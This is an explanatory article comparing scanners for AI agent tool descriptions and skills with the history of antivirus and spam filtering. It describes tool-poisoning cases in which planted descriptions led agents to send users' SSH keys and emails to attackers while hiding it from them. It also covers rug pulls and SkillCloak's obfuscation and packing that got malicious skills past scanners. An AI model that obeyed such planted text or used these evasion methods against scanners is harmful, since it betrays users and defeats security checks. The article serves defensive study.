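# What the history of antivirus and spam filters suggests about scanning AI agents' tool descriptions

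## What is a tool metadata scanner, and why compare it with antivirus and spam filters?

A tool metadata scanner is a security program that checks the text describing an AI agent's tools and classifies it as malicious or not, ideally before any agent has read it. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching a database, sending an email or running a command on somebody's computer. Each such function is a tool. The model's only information about a tool is its metadata, which consists of the name, the description and the parameter schema (the list of inputs the tool accepts). Whoever writes the tool also writes the metadata, so a dishonest author can insert instructions to the agent there.

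Tool metadata scanning products have existed for less than two years. Antivirus programs have checked files since the 1980s, and spam filters have checked email since the 1990s. Throughout, people have studied these defences and changed their files and messages to get past them. This has produced a long record of what attackers try and how defenders respond, which tool scanning doesn't have yet. How far that record applies to the new scanners depends on how they work and what they scan.

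### How a description reaches the model

Most of the tools in question reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A server offers tools. A client is the application in front of the user, such as a code editor or a chat program, and it carries messages between the server and the model. Beretta, Carlock and Pease, in *MCP Tools*, follow one request through the system, from a user who wants a summary of the security alerts on one machine:

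1. The client asks the server for its tools and receives their names, descriptions and parameters.
2. The user types the request.
3. The client sends the model the request together with the metadata of the available tools.
4. The model replies with a tool call, here to a function that fetches alerts, with the machine's name filled in.
5. Depending on the client, the user gets a chance to accept or refuse the call.
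6. The client forwards the call, the server runs the tool, and the client hands the result back to the model to put into words.

The metadata arrives in step 3, but the user's approval comes only in step 5. The model has therefore received every tool description, including those of tools it will never call, before the user can refuse anything. *Jumping the line*, an April 2025 post by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows how an attacker can exploit this order. The firm wrote a tool description that falsely claimed the user's operating system required a certain prefix on every command. The prefix actually gave everyone on the machine access to the user's home directory. Claude Desktop and the other clients the firm tested followed the instruction while using other tools.

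The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but denying a call does nothing about a description already in the model's context. The specification also lets a server change its list of tools over time and vary the list according to the caller's credentials. Since the July 2026 revision, lists may no longer vary from one connection to the next (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Even so, a scanner and a user with different credentials can receive different descriptions from a server that follows every rule, and whoever runs a malicious server has no reason to follow the rules.

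### Tool poisoning

The usual name for this attack, tool poisoning, comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. Its example is a calculator tool that adds two numbers correctly but also accepts a third, free-text input called "sidenote". The tool's description has one accurate line about addition, followed by instructions for the model to read a configuration file and the user's private SSH key (a secret file that gives access to other computers) and pass their contents along as the sidenote. It also includes instructions to hide this from the user and to chat about the mathematics of addition in the meantime.

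Invariant Labs tried the tool in Cursor, an AI code editor, and the agent sent the files. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the key wasn't visible in the dialog. In a second experiment, the company connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one that sent email and a malicious one with another calculator. The calculator's description claimed that all email had to be sent to a particular address. The agent then sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack didn't require anyone to use the calculator. The company also warned of the "rug pull", in which a server shows a harmless description until the user approves it, then replaces it with another.

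These demonstrations used one client and the models of early 2025, and they include no success rates. They show that the route exists, but not how often a current model would comply.

A poisoned tool also doesn't always contain anything that looks like an order. Beretta and colleagues point out that a parameter's name can be enough. If the name implies that the tool takes a summary of the user's environment, a helpful model may supply one unasked. A scanner that reads only descriptions would miss this.

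### Skills are a neighbouring problem

Much of the evidence on scanning concerns agent skills, which differ slightly from tools. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an agent loads to gain an ability. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025. According to the blog nlx64, the agent loads only a skill's metadata at startup and fetches the full instructions when a task matches.

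A language model reads both a skill's instructions and a tool's description, and an attacker can write much the same thing in either. Findings about how well scanners handle hostile prose in skills should therefore apply to tool descriptions, though findings about skills' scripts mostly should not. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious skills for OpenClaw, a popular personal agent. They carried backdoors, programs that steal information, and droppers, which install other malware. Antivirus engines have long scanned for such files, but tool metadata contains no programs, and the code behind a tool may run on a remote machine that the scanner cannot open.

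A skill is also a fixed bundle of files, so a marketplace can fingerprint it and check that users receive what the scanner saw. A tool description is whatever the server sends when a client asks, so it can change after the scan. It is hard to say which is easier to scan overall, since a skill gives the scanner more to recognise and the attacker more places to hide things. But more data is available on skills. *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reports that one earlier VirusTotal analysis covered 35,878 of them.

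### Three ways to reach a verdict

The simplest scanners use rules that search the text for predefined strings or patterns. Cisco AI Defense's *MCP Scanner* comes with rules in YARA, a pattern language that malware analysts already used, and lets users add their own. Such rules are fast and work offline, but they miss anything the rule writers did not think of.

A trained classifier is a statistical model, fitted to labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, that scores each new text. Spam filters made the method familiar. Meta's Prompt Guard is a public example for AI systems, though Meta made it for untrusted text in general rather than tool metadata specifically.

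The third method is to have a language model judge the metadata. Beretta and colleagues use one short prompt to ask a model whether any tool shows signs of data theft, misdirection, added addresses, elevated permissions or encoded text, and to answer yes or no with a reason. The model passed a simple addition tool. It flagged one whose description forced every answer into rhyme and another that skimmed 0.5% off payments. The researchers wrote these examples themselves, and they present the prompt as a demonstration that is unfit for production use.

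ClawHub's *Claw Secure Auditor* (2026) provides an example of a verdict from daily use. ClawHub is OpenClaw's skill marketplace. In March 2026 its scanner, ClawScan, used the model GPT-5 mini to judge a skill that was supposed to be a security checker, and rated it "suspicious" with high confidence. The skill's documentation claimed VirusTotal features and requested an API key, but its script only ran local checks and exempted itself from them. A pattern rule would struggle to catch this because the problem is a mismatch between the documentation and the script. According to ClawHub's reports, ClawScan reads the files without running them.

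Most products mix these methods, and some have changed hands. Invariant Labs followed its calculator within ten days with a scanner, announced in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025). By August 2025, the security company Snyk was recommending MCP-Scan to its own users in *How to Detect Tool Poisoning in MCP Server Security* (2025). The program is now Snyk Agent Scan, and the old package just installs the new one, according to Rubinlake's *Agent Scan*. Cisco has separate scanners for MCP servers and for skills. At the launch of its MCP scanner, Cisco said it built the tool because most existing ones concentrated on code, while threats can sit in definitions and metadata. *AI Agent Skill Security Scanners* compares Cisco's skill scanner with SkillSpector, from the chip maker NVIDIA.

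| Scanner | Owner | What it inspects | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Scan (formerly MCP-Scan) | Snyk | MCP servers and skills | Local checks plus Snyk's online service |
| MCP Scanner | Cisco | Tools, prompts, resources and instructions of MCP servers; optionally their source code | YARA rules, a language model, Cisco's online service |
| Skill Scanner | Cisco | Skills | Pattern rules, code analysis, a language model |
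| SkillSpector | NVIDIA | Skills | 64 patterns in 16 categories, code analysis, an optional language model |
| A.I.G | Tencent | Skills, as ClawHub uses it | Search for vulnerability patterns in agent instructions |
| ClawScan | OpenClaw | Skills and plugins on ClawHub | A language model that also weighs other scanners' findings |

Platforms also scan, but not for every customer. Anthropic has checked add-ons for its Claude models for malicious code since August 2026, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 seats, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026).

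Scanning a tool can itself be risky. A conventional file scanner can read a suspicious program without launching it, but to get the descriptions from a server on the user's own machine, Agent Scan has to start that server by running the command in the configuration file. Snyk therefore asks for consent first and advises using a sandbox (an isolated environment) for anything untrusted.

### ClawHub borrows an antivirus service

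Antivirus and the scanning of agent tools overlapped directly in February 2026, when OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill published on ClawHub. VirusTotal, a Google service, runs submitted files through dozens of antivirus engines and pools the results. The announcement followed reports of hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, which The Hacker News (2026) recounts.

To scan a skill, ClawHub first bundles its files into an archive in a standard way and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. It looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database and uploads the whole bundle if it finds no finished AI analysis there. Code Insight, a VirusTotal feature that uses Google's Gemini model, then reads the skill, starting with its instruction file. It summarises whether the skill downloads and runs outside code, touches sensitive data, uses the network,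 or contains instructions that could push an agent into unsafe behaviour. ClawHub automatically approves skills judged benign, keeps suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily in case a clean one has become malicious.

The maintainers called the arrangement "not a silver bullet". They wrote that a skill that uses ordinary language to direct an agent towards harm will not trigger a virus signature, and that a carefully crafted prompt injection (text that smuggles instructions to a model) will not show up in a threat database. The defence is still useful for skills, but these two gaps are nearly the whole problem for tool descriptions, because a poisoned description is written entirely in ordinary language. The fingerprints and antivirus engines would contribute very little, and detection would depend almost entirely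 on the language model.

ClawHub itself moved in that direction. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* still lists VirusTotal, but as "telemetry" that supplements ClawScan's analysis. When OpenClaw added SkillSpector on 1 June 2026, it called traditional malware scanning "a relatively solved problem" and said that identifying agentic risk was not. According to Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, malicious skills had kept getting through that spring, while VirusTotal and ClawScan did most of the screening. OpenClaw's current documentation lists SkillSpector, A.I.G and ClawScan's risk analysis, but no longer includes VirusTotal. The main test is now coherence, meaning whether a skill's name, summary, requested powers and contents fit what a user would reasonably expect.

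### What the three contests have in common

An antivirus program checks a file before it runs, a spam filter checks a message before it reaches the inbox, and a metadata scanner checks a tool description before the model reads it. In all three cases, the defender has to decide largely from the item itself, and an attacker can learn how the defender decides, change the item and try again. Learning this can be very easy for tool metadata, because Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector are open source and anyone can read their rules. In a rug pull, the attacker doesn't even need to resubmit the description, because the server can change it after the scan.

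Tests of such defences use three measures. Recall is the share of malicious items that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. The base rate is the share of all scanned items that are malicious.

*Technical Report* (2026), a survey of major skill marketplaces, found 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, a rough base rate of about 2%. It also found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of the skills, or roughly 530, so the base rate depends heavily on whether one counts only deliberate attacks or every critical issue. If only attacks count, even a scanner that rarely flags harmless skills can raise more false alarms than true ones.

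## Can attackers escape signatures by rewriting the same attack?

They can, and virus writers learned how to do it early on. A signature is a fixed pattern of bytes or text that an analyst takes from a known attack and a scanner looks for in new files. If the attacker changes that part of the file and the attack still works, the scanner misses it. Antivirus companies still kept up with most of this rewriting, because a virus, however disguised, must eventually give the processor instructions it can run. A poisoned tool description only has to be something a language model can interpret, so it is much less clear what feature would survive rewriting for a scanner to detect.

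### String signatures and encrypted viruses

*Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes the early contest between virus writers and antivirus developers from the perspective of an engineer at the antivirus company Symantec. By November 1996, virus writers had produced more than 10,000 viruses for PCs running DOS, up from a handful six years earlier.

The first viruses to infect program files were easy to find because they attached an identical copy of themselves to each program they infected. An analyst picked out a sequence of instructions that appeared in every copy of the virus and nowhere else, then added it to the scanner's list. The scanner searched the whole of each program on the computer for every sequence on the list.

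That took a long time on the PCs of the day, so antivirus programmers looked for shortcuts. Almost all viruses were under 4 kilobytes long, and most attached themselves to the beginning or the end of a file. A scanner could read less than 8 kilobytes of each program and still catch the vast majority. Entry-point scanning cut the work further. A program's entry point is the first instruction the computer executes when somebody launches it. Almost all file viruses took control there, since that guaranteed they would run. They either sat at the entry point or placed a jump there to code elsewhere in the file. The scanner followed the same path:

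1. Go to the program's entry point.
2. If the instruction there jumps to another place, go to that place and look again.
3. On reaching an instruction that doesn't jump, search the bytes there for signatures.

Virus writers responded with encryption. An encrypted virus consists of a scrambled body and a small decryption routine. When the user launches the infected program, the routine unscrambles the body in memory and runs it. The virus usually scrambles its body with a new key each time it infects another program, so the body looks different in each file and a signature taken from one copy won't match the others.

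The decryption routine has to stay readable because the processor runs it first. It was also the same in every infection, so analysts took their signatures from it. But these routines were short, often with only 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, and a pattern that short is more likely to appear in a harmless program by chance. Nachenberg distinguishes two errors that became more common as a result. In a false identification, the scanner flags a clean program. In a misidentification, it finds an infection but names the wrong virus.

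Antivirus programmers reduced both errors with a second check called x-raying. When the scanner found what looked like a decryption routine, it tried to decrypt the virus on the assumption that the virus used one of a few simple encryption methods, then examined the result. This often worked, because a high percentage of encrypted viruses used weak encryption.

### Generic decryption

The polymorphic virus removed the last constant bytes. It carries a mutation engine, which writes a new decryption routine for each infection, using different instructions to do the same job. The engine can't change instructions at random, because the altered program would usually crash and reveal the virus. Most engines were far more complex than the rest of the virus, and some could produce billions of billions of billions of different routines.

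At first, analysts wrote a separate detection program for each engine, based on the style of code it tended to produce. These programs required thorough analysis, slowed the scanner down, and raised false alarms because a good engine's output is hard to tell from legitimate code. *Hunting For Metamorphic*, a white paper by Ször and Ferrie that Symantec printed in 2003, describes the arrival of the well-known Dark Avenger Mutation Engine. In tests by the researcher Vesselin Bontchev, most scanners missed some of the infected files, occasionally as many as 10%. Users replaced the files that the scanner caught, but the missed infections kept spreading, and eventually every file on a machine could be infected without the scanner detecting any of them.

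The better answer, which several companies adopted in the mid-1990s, was generic decryption. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner loads the suspect program into an emulator, a piece of software that imitates a processor, so that the program can run without touching the real computer.
2. The emulator executes the program from its entry point. If a polymorphic virus is present, its own decryption routine now unscrambles its body into the emulator's memory.
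3. At regular intervals, the scanner searches the parts of memory that have changed for ordinary signatures.
4. A control module decides whether to continue or give up.

Generic decryption worked because the body underneath the encryption was still identical in every infection. The virus had to decrypt that body before it could do anything, so the complexity of the encryption no longer mattered. The scanner could also match the full body instead of a few bytes of a decryption routine, which reduced false alarms and let it identify the exact strain. According to Nachenberg, virus writers often spent weeks or months on an elaborate mutation engine, while an analyst with generic decryption could add detection for the resulting virus in minutes or hours.

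The weak point of emulation was deciding when to stop. Most programs are clean, and a clean program never produces a virus body that would end the search. If the scanner emulated each program for five minutes, it would catch almost every polymorphic virus, but it would be too slow for ordinary users. If it gave up after 15 instructions, a virus could escape by starting with instructions that do nothing. Nachenberg compares this to the halting problem, which is to work out whether any given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every other program. In 1997 antivirus researchers had no agreed solution, and each product used its own rule for when to stop. Bistro, a Windows virus from 2000, could place a block of useless code in front of itself that ran for millions of steps, so that the emulator would give up before reaching the virus.

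An emulator also had to imitate the right processor. A virus that used instructions specific to an older processor might fail to decrypt in an emulator of a newer one but still spread on old computers. Emulating every file for each of some twenty processor types would have made the scanner unusable.

### Viruses with no constant body

Each generation of a metamorphic virus rewrites the virus's entire code into a different form that does the same thing, so there is no constant body, and there is no decryption routine either. With a polymorphic virus, as Ször and Ferrie explain, a scanner can take a snapshot of the complete decrypted body at some moment during execution, but there is no such moment with a complex metamorphic virus.

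Signatures could still catch some early viruses that rewrote their own code. Regswap, from December 1998, used the same code in every generation but changed which registers (the processor's small storage slots) held its values. A signature with wildcards in the right places could still match it. Ghost, from May 2000, shuffled its ten subroutines, which gives 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, but search strings could still find it. Zperm, from the summer of 2000, added and removed jumps and junk instructions throughout its code and replaced some instructions with equivalents. It never rebuilt a constant version of itself, so no search string worked on the file or in memory.

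Analysts could still detect such viruses by finding something else that stayed the same. Puron always executed the same instructions in the same order with junk in between, so a scanner could split the code into instructions, skip the junk and check the order. The DOS virus ACG varied its code much more, but two registers always held the same values when one class of ACG viruses made a certain call to the operating system, and an emulator could watch for such calls. Evol hid its constant data inside changing code, but it had to put the data together before passing it to the system, and an emulator could read it then.

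Other detection methods were cruder. The virus Zmist enlarged one section of a program in memory by at least 32 kilobytes without enlarging it on disk. A scanner could look for this mismatch, but legitimate compressed programs also have it.

Scanners therefore went from matching the bytes in the file to matching the order of the instructions, and then to matching the program's requests to the operating system. Each change made scanning take more computation. Ször and Ferrie write that detecting a single difficult virus could slow a scanner by 5–15%, and that most products still missed ACG from time to time even though it appeared regularly in a well-known test. They also say that metamorphic viruses for DOS never became a significant problem for users. They expected the Windows versions to be worse, though they were writing for a company that sold the defence.

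### What the impossibility proofs show

By the time polymorphic viruses appeared, *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) had already shown that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly evolved copy of itself, whether or not it does damage.

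The argument starts by assuming the opposite. Suppose somebody has written a perfect detector, D, which takes any program and always answers correctly. A virus writer could then include D in a new program and have the program consult D about itself:

```
program CONTRARY:
    if D(CONTRARY) answers "virus":
        stop
    otherwise:
        infect another program
```

If D answers "virus", the program stops and infects nothing, so it isn't a virus and D is wrong. If D answers "not a virus", the program infects something, and D is wrong again. So a perfect D cannot exist. Cohen used the same argument to show that no procedure can always tell whether two programs are versions of one virus, which is the problem with polymorphic viruses. He extended the result to detectors that judge a program by its behaviour.

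The proof leaves open whether every virus might have its own perfect detector. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) showed that some don't. It describes a virus containing a subroutine that it runs before spreading. If the subroutine returns "true", the program stops. Otherwise the virus replaces the subroutine with a random program and spreads. Because the replacement can be any program, it can be a detector written for this virus. A copy containing that detector spreads only if the detector says the copy isn't infected, so the detector is wrong about that copy. Even an analyst who fully understands a sample of the virus therefore can't write a detector for it that is right about every program.

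Real scanners only have to recognise known viruses of limited length. Spinellis proved that doing even this reliably is NP-complete if the virus mutates. NP-complete problems are a large group for which nobody has found a method that stays fast as the problem grows, and a fast method for one would give fast methods for all of them.

The proof builds a virus that solves such a puzzle as it spreads. The puzzle is whether any combination of true and false values for a logical formula's N variables makes the whole formula true. The virus has a copying rule *f* that contains the formula, a flag *s* that starts as false, and a counter *c* that starts at 0. Each generation reads the counter's binary digits as one combination of values and sets the flag to true if that combination makes the formula true. Once true, the flag stays true. The counter then goes up by one, until it reaches 2<sup>N</sup>.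 The program (*f*, true, 2<sup>N</sup>) is a descendant of the original (*f*, false, 0) only if some combination makes the formula true. A detector that could always determine quickly and correctly whether one program is a descendant of another would therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

Evans points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that these proofs show only that a detector must be wrong about some inputs. It could still be right nearly all the time. Those inputs are also unusual. Chess and White remark that no user would object if a scanner flagged a program that contains nearly all of a virus but happens to stop before spreading. Spinellis describes a "good-enough" detector for the puzzle virus. The detector reports every program that contains the copying rule *f*, ignoring the flag and the counter. It catches every real copy in time proportional to the length of the program,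 and hardly anybody would have the programs it wrongly reports.

Cohen also made clear that any particular virus can be detected. His example virus marks the files it has infected with a fixed number in the first line, so that it won't infect them twice. A replacement for the system's run command can check the first line and refuse to start such files. But every detection scheme has some virus that gets around it, and here the virus writer only has to shorten the number by one digit for the check to fail. Cohen doesn't call the marked line a "signature", as 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) notes, but antivirus companies would repeat this exchange with virus writers for decades.

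*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) brings the same mathematics closer to tool descriptions. It studies filters that check text from a language model, but part of its argument applies to any message and its recipient. A very simple program can perfectly enforce a rule against a fixed list of phrases, but no program can perfectly enforce a rule against every message that would lead its recipient to do something harmful. The second result assumes an ideal recipient that carries out any program it receives exactly, with unlimited time and memory.

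Amer and colleagues say that an agent reading documents is not such a recipient. They also show that if messages have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle, although the proof gives no way to build it. Their theorem therefore doesn't rule out a perfect scanner for tool descriptions. It does highlight a mismatch for people who write signature rules, because a scanner can flawlessly enforce a ban on certain wordings, while the people who deploy it want to ban certain effects.

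The theorem also sets no minimum on a filter's average error rate. That average can mislead anyway, because attackers choose what they submit. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, where α is the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker gets something harmful past the filter, and λ is the least damage this does. This bound holds however well the filter handles everything else. If one use in 1,000 came from an attacker who succeeded nine times in ten and did $10,000 of damage each time, the loss would average at least $9 per use. Evaluations should therefore measure σ, the success rate of someone trying to get past the filter.

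### Rewritten skills against eight scanners

Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a roughly similar measurement for agent skills in *Cloak and Detonate*. Their program, SkillCloak, alters a malicious skill until a chosen scanner no longer flags it. They surveyed nine skill scanners and report results for eight, including Cisco's. They assume that the attacker can read each scanner's rules, which is realistic because all of these scanners are open source.

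The samples were 1,613 malicious skills from an archive of ClawHub, including some that stole data or passwords, installed other malware or injected prompts. Six of the scanners ran on the full set. The other two, Cisco's and one called Nova, ran on a random 100 because they used a language model to judge the skills, which is expensive.

SkillCloak makes two kinds of change. The first, called structural obfuscation, rewrites the details that a scanner's rules match, or separates details that must appear together to trigger a rule. After every edit, SkillCloak runs the scanner again and keeps the edit only if it produces fewer warnings and leaves in place the parts that the attack depends on, such as its destination address. This resembles metamorphism because it changes the attack's form while preserving its function.

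The second kind is packing, a term from conventional malware. SkillCloak encodes the whole original skill, stores it where the scanner doesn't read, and puts a harmless-looking skill in front of it. An agent that uses the harmless-looking skill restores the original and follows it. This resembles an encrypted virus, which has a readable routine and a hidden body.

The bypass rate is the share of skills that a scanner flagged at first and passed after the change. For the two scanners with language-model judges, a pass meant no warnings rated high or critical. Packing got at least 96% of flagged skills past each of the other six scanners, and more than 90% past both Cisco's and Nova. Structural obfuscation got 96% past Cisco's scanner and more than 80% past five of the other six. The exception was Vigile, at 67.7%. Ji and colleagues also counted how many warnings disappeared:

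| Scanner | Main method | Fall in warnings after obfuscation | Fall in warnings after packing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huifer | Text patterns | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| Caterpillar | Text patterns, optional language model | 97.1% | 99.8% |
| Headyzhang | Code structure | 83.3% | 99.9% |
| Vigile | Text patterns | 84.0% | 99.9% |
| Qualixar | Code structure | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Pors | Existing code-checking tools | 81.0% | 99.8% |
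| Cisco | YARA rules, language model | 88.6% | 96.2% |
| Nova | Keywords, similarity of meaning, language model | 45.9% | 96.6% |

Nova, which compares meanings as well as words, stood out by keeping more than half of its warnings when SkillCloak only rewrote the skills. Cisco's scanner also has a language model, but its high bypass rate needs some care in interpretation because SkillCloak moved the telling passages out of the main instruction file, so a model reading only that file would never see them. SkillCloak did not try to word those passages so that a model reading them would judge them safe.

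Changing a skill at random wouldn't have worked. An earlier evasion method called VulMask, run on the same skills, didn't lower the number of warnings from any of the eight scanners and raised it for five. The edits have to target the scanners' rules. SkillCloak could read those rules and rescan without limit, so an attacker facing a private scanner would have a harder time.

An altered skill is useful to an attacker only if it still works. To test this, Ji and colleagues ran SkillsBench, a set of 87 ordinary agent tasks that rely on skills, with the original skills and with obfuscated and packed versions. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, completed 52.6% of tasks with the originals, 53.5% after obfuscation and 55.5% after packing. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 51.7% with the originals, 62.0% after obfuscation and 55.9% after packing. All of these differences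 were small enough to be due to chance.

This shows that the changes don't break useful skills, which isn't quite the same as showing that the attacks still work. The paper's own sandbox detector provides better evidence of that, because it flags a skill only when it does something harmful while running. It flagged 87.6% of 622 real malicious skills in their original form, 83.8% after obfuscation and 90.5% after packing, so most of the altered attacks evidently still worked.

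The study's main weakness is its samples. The researchers identified the 1,613 skills from published lists of malicious publishers, names and file fingerprints, so somebody had already caught every one of them. These samples are suitable for testing whether a detected skill can be made undetectable, but they can't be used to measure how many malicious skills the scanners already miss, and attacks that nobody has noticed may look quite different. Ji and colleagues call the resulting labels noisy and partly circular, and they used other collections to evaluate their own detector.

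### What stays constant in a sentence?

Only part of this carries over to tool descriptions. Packing needs somewhere to store the hidden skill and a script to restore it, and tool metadata has neither. Much of the obfuscation also involved scripts and commands. That leaves an attacker with rewording the poisoned description.

The few tests on descriptions alone suggest that rewriting an attack is often enough to defeat fixed rules. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) tested a simple scanner on 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public MCP servers. The scanner looked for phrases typical of instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios (44%), all through the check for phrases. The check for encoded text never fired because it recognised two common encodings and the scenarios used a third, equally simple one. Cohen's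 virus writer escaped detection in much the same way, by dropping a digit.

In *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026), most detectors caught descriptions that used a conspicuous label to claim importance, but none detected more than 6.4% of the descriptions that the researchers had optimised. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) found that trained classifiers beat YARA rules by a wide margin, and that no single feature marked a description as malicious, because that depended on the context as a whole. This is a problem for people writing signatures, since signatures rely on such a feature.

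The most concrete candidate for an equivalent to the constant body of a polymorphic virus is the set of details that the attack can't do without. In Invariant Labs' email experiment, the malicious description had to contain the attacker's address so that the agent would send the messages there. A scanner can look for addresses, file paths and the names of other tools, which are hard to paraphrase but easy to replace. A new email address is free, so a list of known bad ones only catches attackers who reuse them. Some attacks don't need an address at all. In the calculator example, the agent sent the stolen key to the attacker's server as an ordinary input to the tool, and the description could have referred to the key without naming the file.

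A scanner could instead look for the meaning of the text. Every paraphrase of "send the user's private key along with the numbers" has the same meaning, and a language model can recognise the request in most of its forms. When Ji and colleagues asked a plain agent whether each of the 622 real malicious skills was malicious, it caught 84.1% of the originals and 79.4% of the obfuscated versions. Cisco's scanner, running on its rules, fell from 98.6% to 10.1%. This comparison favours the agent, because the obfuscation was designed to evade Cisco's rules and not to fool the agent. An attacker who targeted the agent would presumably do better. The result still suggests that a scanner that reads for meaning catches nearly as many attacks when someone rewrites the text only to evade a list of rules.

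A language model that reads descriptions is therefore the closest thing tool scanning has to generic decryption. Both methods give the suspect item to a substitute for its target and examine the result. Generic decryption was guaranteed to expose the virus's code if emulation ran long enough, because the virus had to decrypt itself to run and the emulator did what a real processor would have done. A language model has no equivalent step that turns every paraphrase into one standard text that a scanner could compare with a list, and the scanner's model may interpret a sentence differently from the agent's.

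*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that a filter much faster than the model it protects can't always recognise harmful prompts. The proof starts from any language model and constructs a similar one, along with disguised prompts that produce the same harmful behaviour as the plain ones. A filter with too little computing time can barely tell the disguised prompts from innocent ones. Because the model is specially built, the proof isn't evidence about the models that agents use today. It does suggest that a scanner much faster than the model it protects has the same problem as an antivirus emulator that stops after 15 instructions.

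Rewriting an attack has become easier in some ways. Virus writers needed a mutation engine, which was difficult to program, because their viruses spread without them and had to change on their own. The author of a poisoned tool description keeps control of the server and can ask any language model for a hundred rewordings. The server could then give each customer a different one, and a signature made from one victim's copy might never match the next. But the attacker has to test the rewordings, because an agent may follow one phrasing and ignore another, whereas a processor runs equivalent code the same way each time.

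Defenders could write rules broad enough to cover all the variants and accept some false alarms, as Spinellis's good-enough detector does. A rule might flag any description that tells the model how to use a different tool, or that asks it to keep something from the user. In virus detection, broad rules caused few false alarms because innocent programs rarely looked like the virus. They are more likely to flag harmless tool descriptions, whose normal purpose is to tell a model what to do. The simple scanner in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* missed more than half of the attacks and flagged 9 of the 125 harmless descriptions, or 7.2%. At that rate, a user with 50 harmless tools would get three or four false warnings.

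## What happens when a filter learns from examples?

A filter that learns from examples can catch attacks that no analyst has written a rule for, but it also gives attackers a new way past it. Because the filter weighs signs of harm against signs of innocence, an attacker can leave the harmful part of a message alone and add enough innocent material to outweigh it. Researchers demonstrated this on spam filters in 2004 and 2005, and on a commercial antivirus product in 2019. Attackers could try the same thing with poisoned tool descriptions, and in one respect their job is easier than a spammer's, because the innocent wording they need to copy is public.

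### How a word gets its spam probability

Email products of the late 1990s let users write their own rules against junk mail, but users had to keep revising them as the junk changed. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) instead describes a program trained on messages that somebody had already sorted into junk and legitimate mail. The method, naive Bayes, uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for working out how probable a cause is given the evidence. The program estimates how often each word appears in each kind of mail. For a new message, it multiplies the estimates for the message's words, once for junk and once for legitimate mail, and compares the results. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words within each kind of mail occur independently of each other, and it works well even though that assumption is false.

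The program used the 500 most informative features, including words, phrases such as "Free Money", and traits such as whether the message had an attachment or came from a university address. Losing a legitimate message is worse than receiving a junk one, so the program classified a message as junk only if it calculated the probability that it was junk to be above 99.9%.

Sahami and colleagues tested their filter on 251 messages that arrived after the ones used for training. Using words alone, it caught 94.3% of the junk, and 97.1% of the messages it flagged were junk. With the phrases and other traits added, these figures rose to 98.3% and 100%. The filter did worse on a week of one user's actual mail. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and flagged 3 of 177 legitimate ones, including a junk message that somebody had forwarded with a comment.

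The programmer Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, made the idea popular with a simpler version. He had spent about six months writing rules by hand. Merely looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, but the last few percent were very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate mail. His statistical filter works like this:

1. Collect spam and legitimate mail, about 4,000 messages of each in Graham's case.
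2. For each word, divide its occurrences in spam by the number of spam messages to get *b*. Do the same with legitimate mail to get *g*.
3. Calculate the word's spam probability, *p* = *b* / (*b* + *g*).
4. When a new message arrives, pick out the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 in either direction.
5. Combine them with the formula P = Πp / (Πp + Π(1−p)), where Π means "multiply together the values for all the chosen words".
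6. Treat the message as spam if P is above 0.9.

For example, suppose "cash" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 3 of 500 legitimate ones. Then *b* is 0.2, *g* is 0.006, and the word's spam probability is 0.971, as Graham (2002) calculates in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*

Graham also adjusted the filter by trial and error. He doubled the counts from legitimate mail to reduce false alarms, kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99, and gave words the filter had never seen a probability of 0.4. The filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and flagged no legitimate ones. These figures come from Graham's mail alone, and he worried in *Plan for Spam FAQ* that it might be unusually easy to filter because it was full of references to programming.

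### How harmless words change the score

Suppose a message contains three telling words, with spam probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90. The spammer then adds four harmless words, each with a probability of 0.05:

| Message | Πp | Π(1−p) | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three suspicious words | 0.84645 | 0.00005 | 0.9999 |
| The same words plus four harmless ones | 0.0000053 | 0.0000407 | 0.11 |

The message still contains all the suspicious words, but its score has fallen from near certainty to well below Graham's cutoff of 0.9. Each harmless word divides the odds that the message is spam by 19, because 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Three such words would have been enough to get under the cutoff, bringing the score down to about 0.71.

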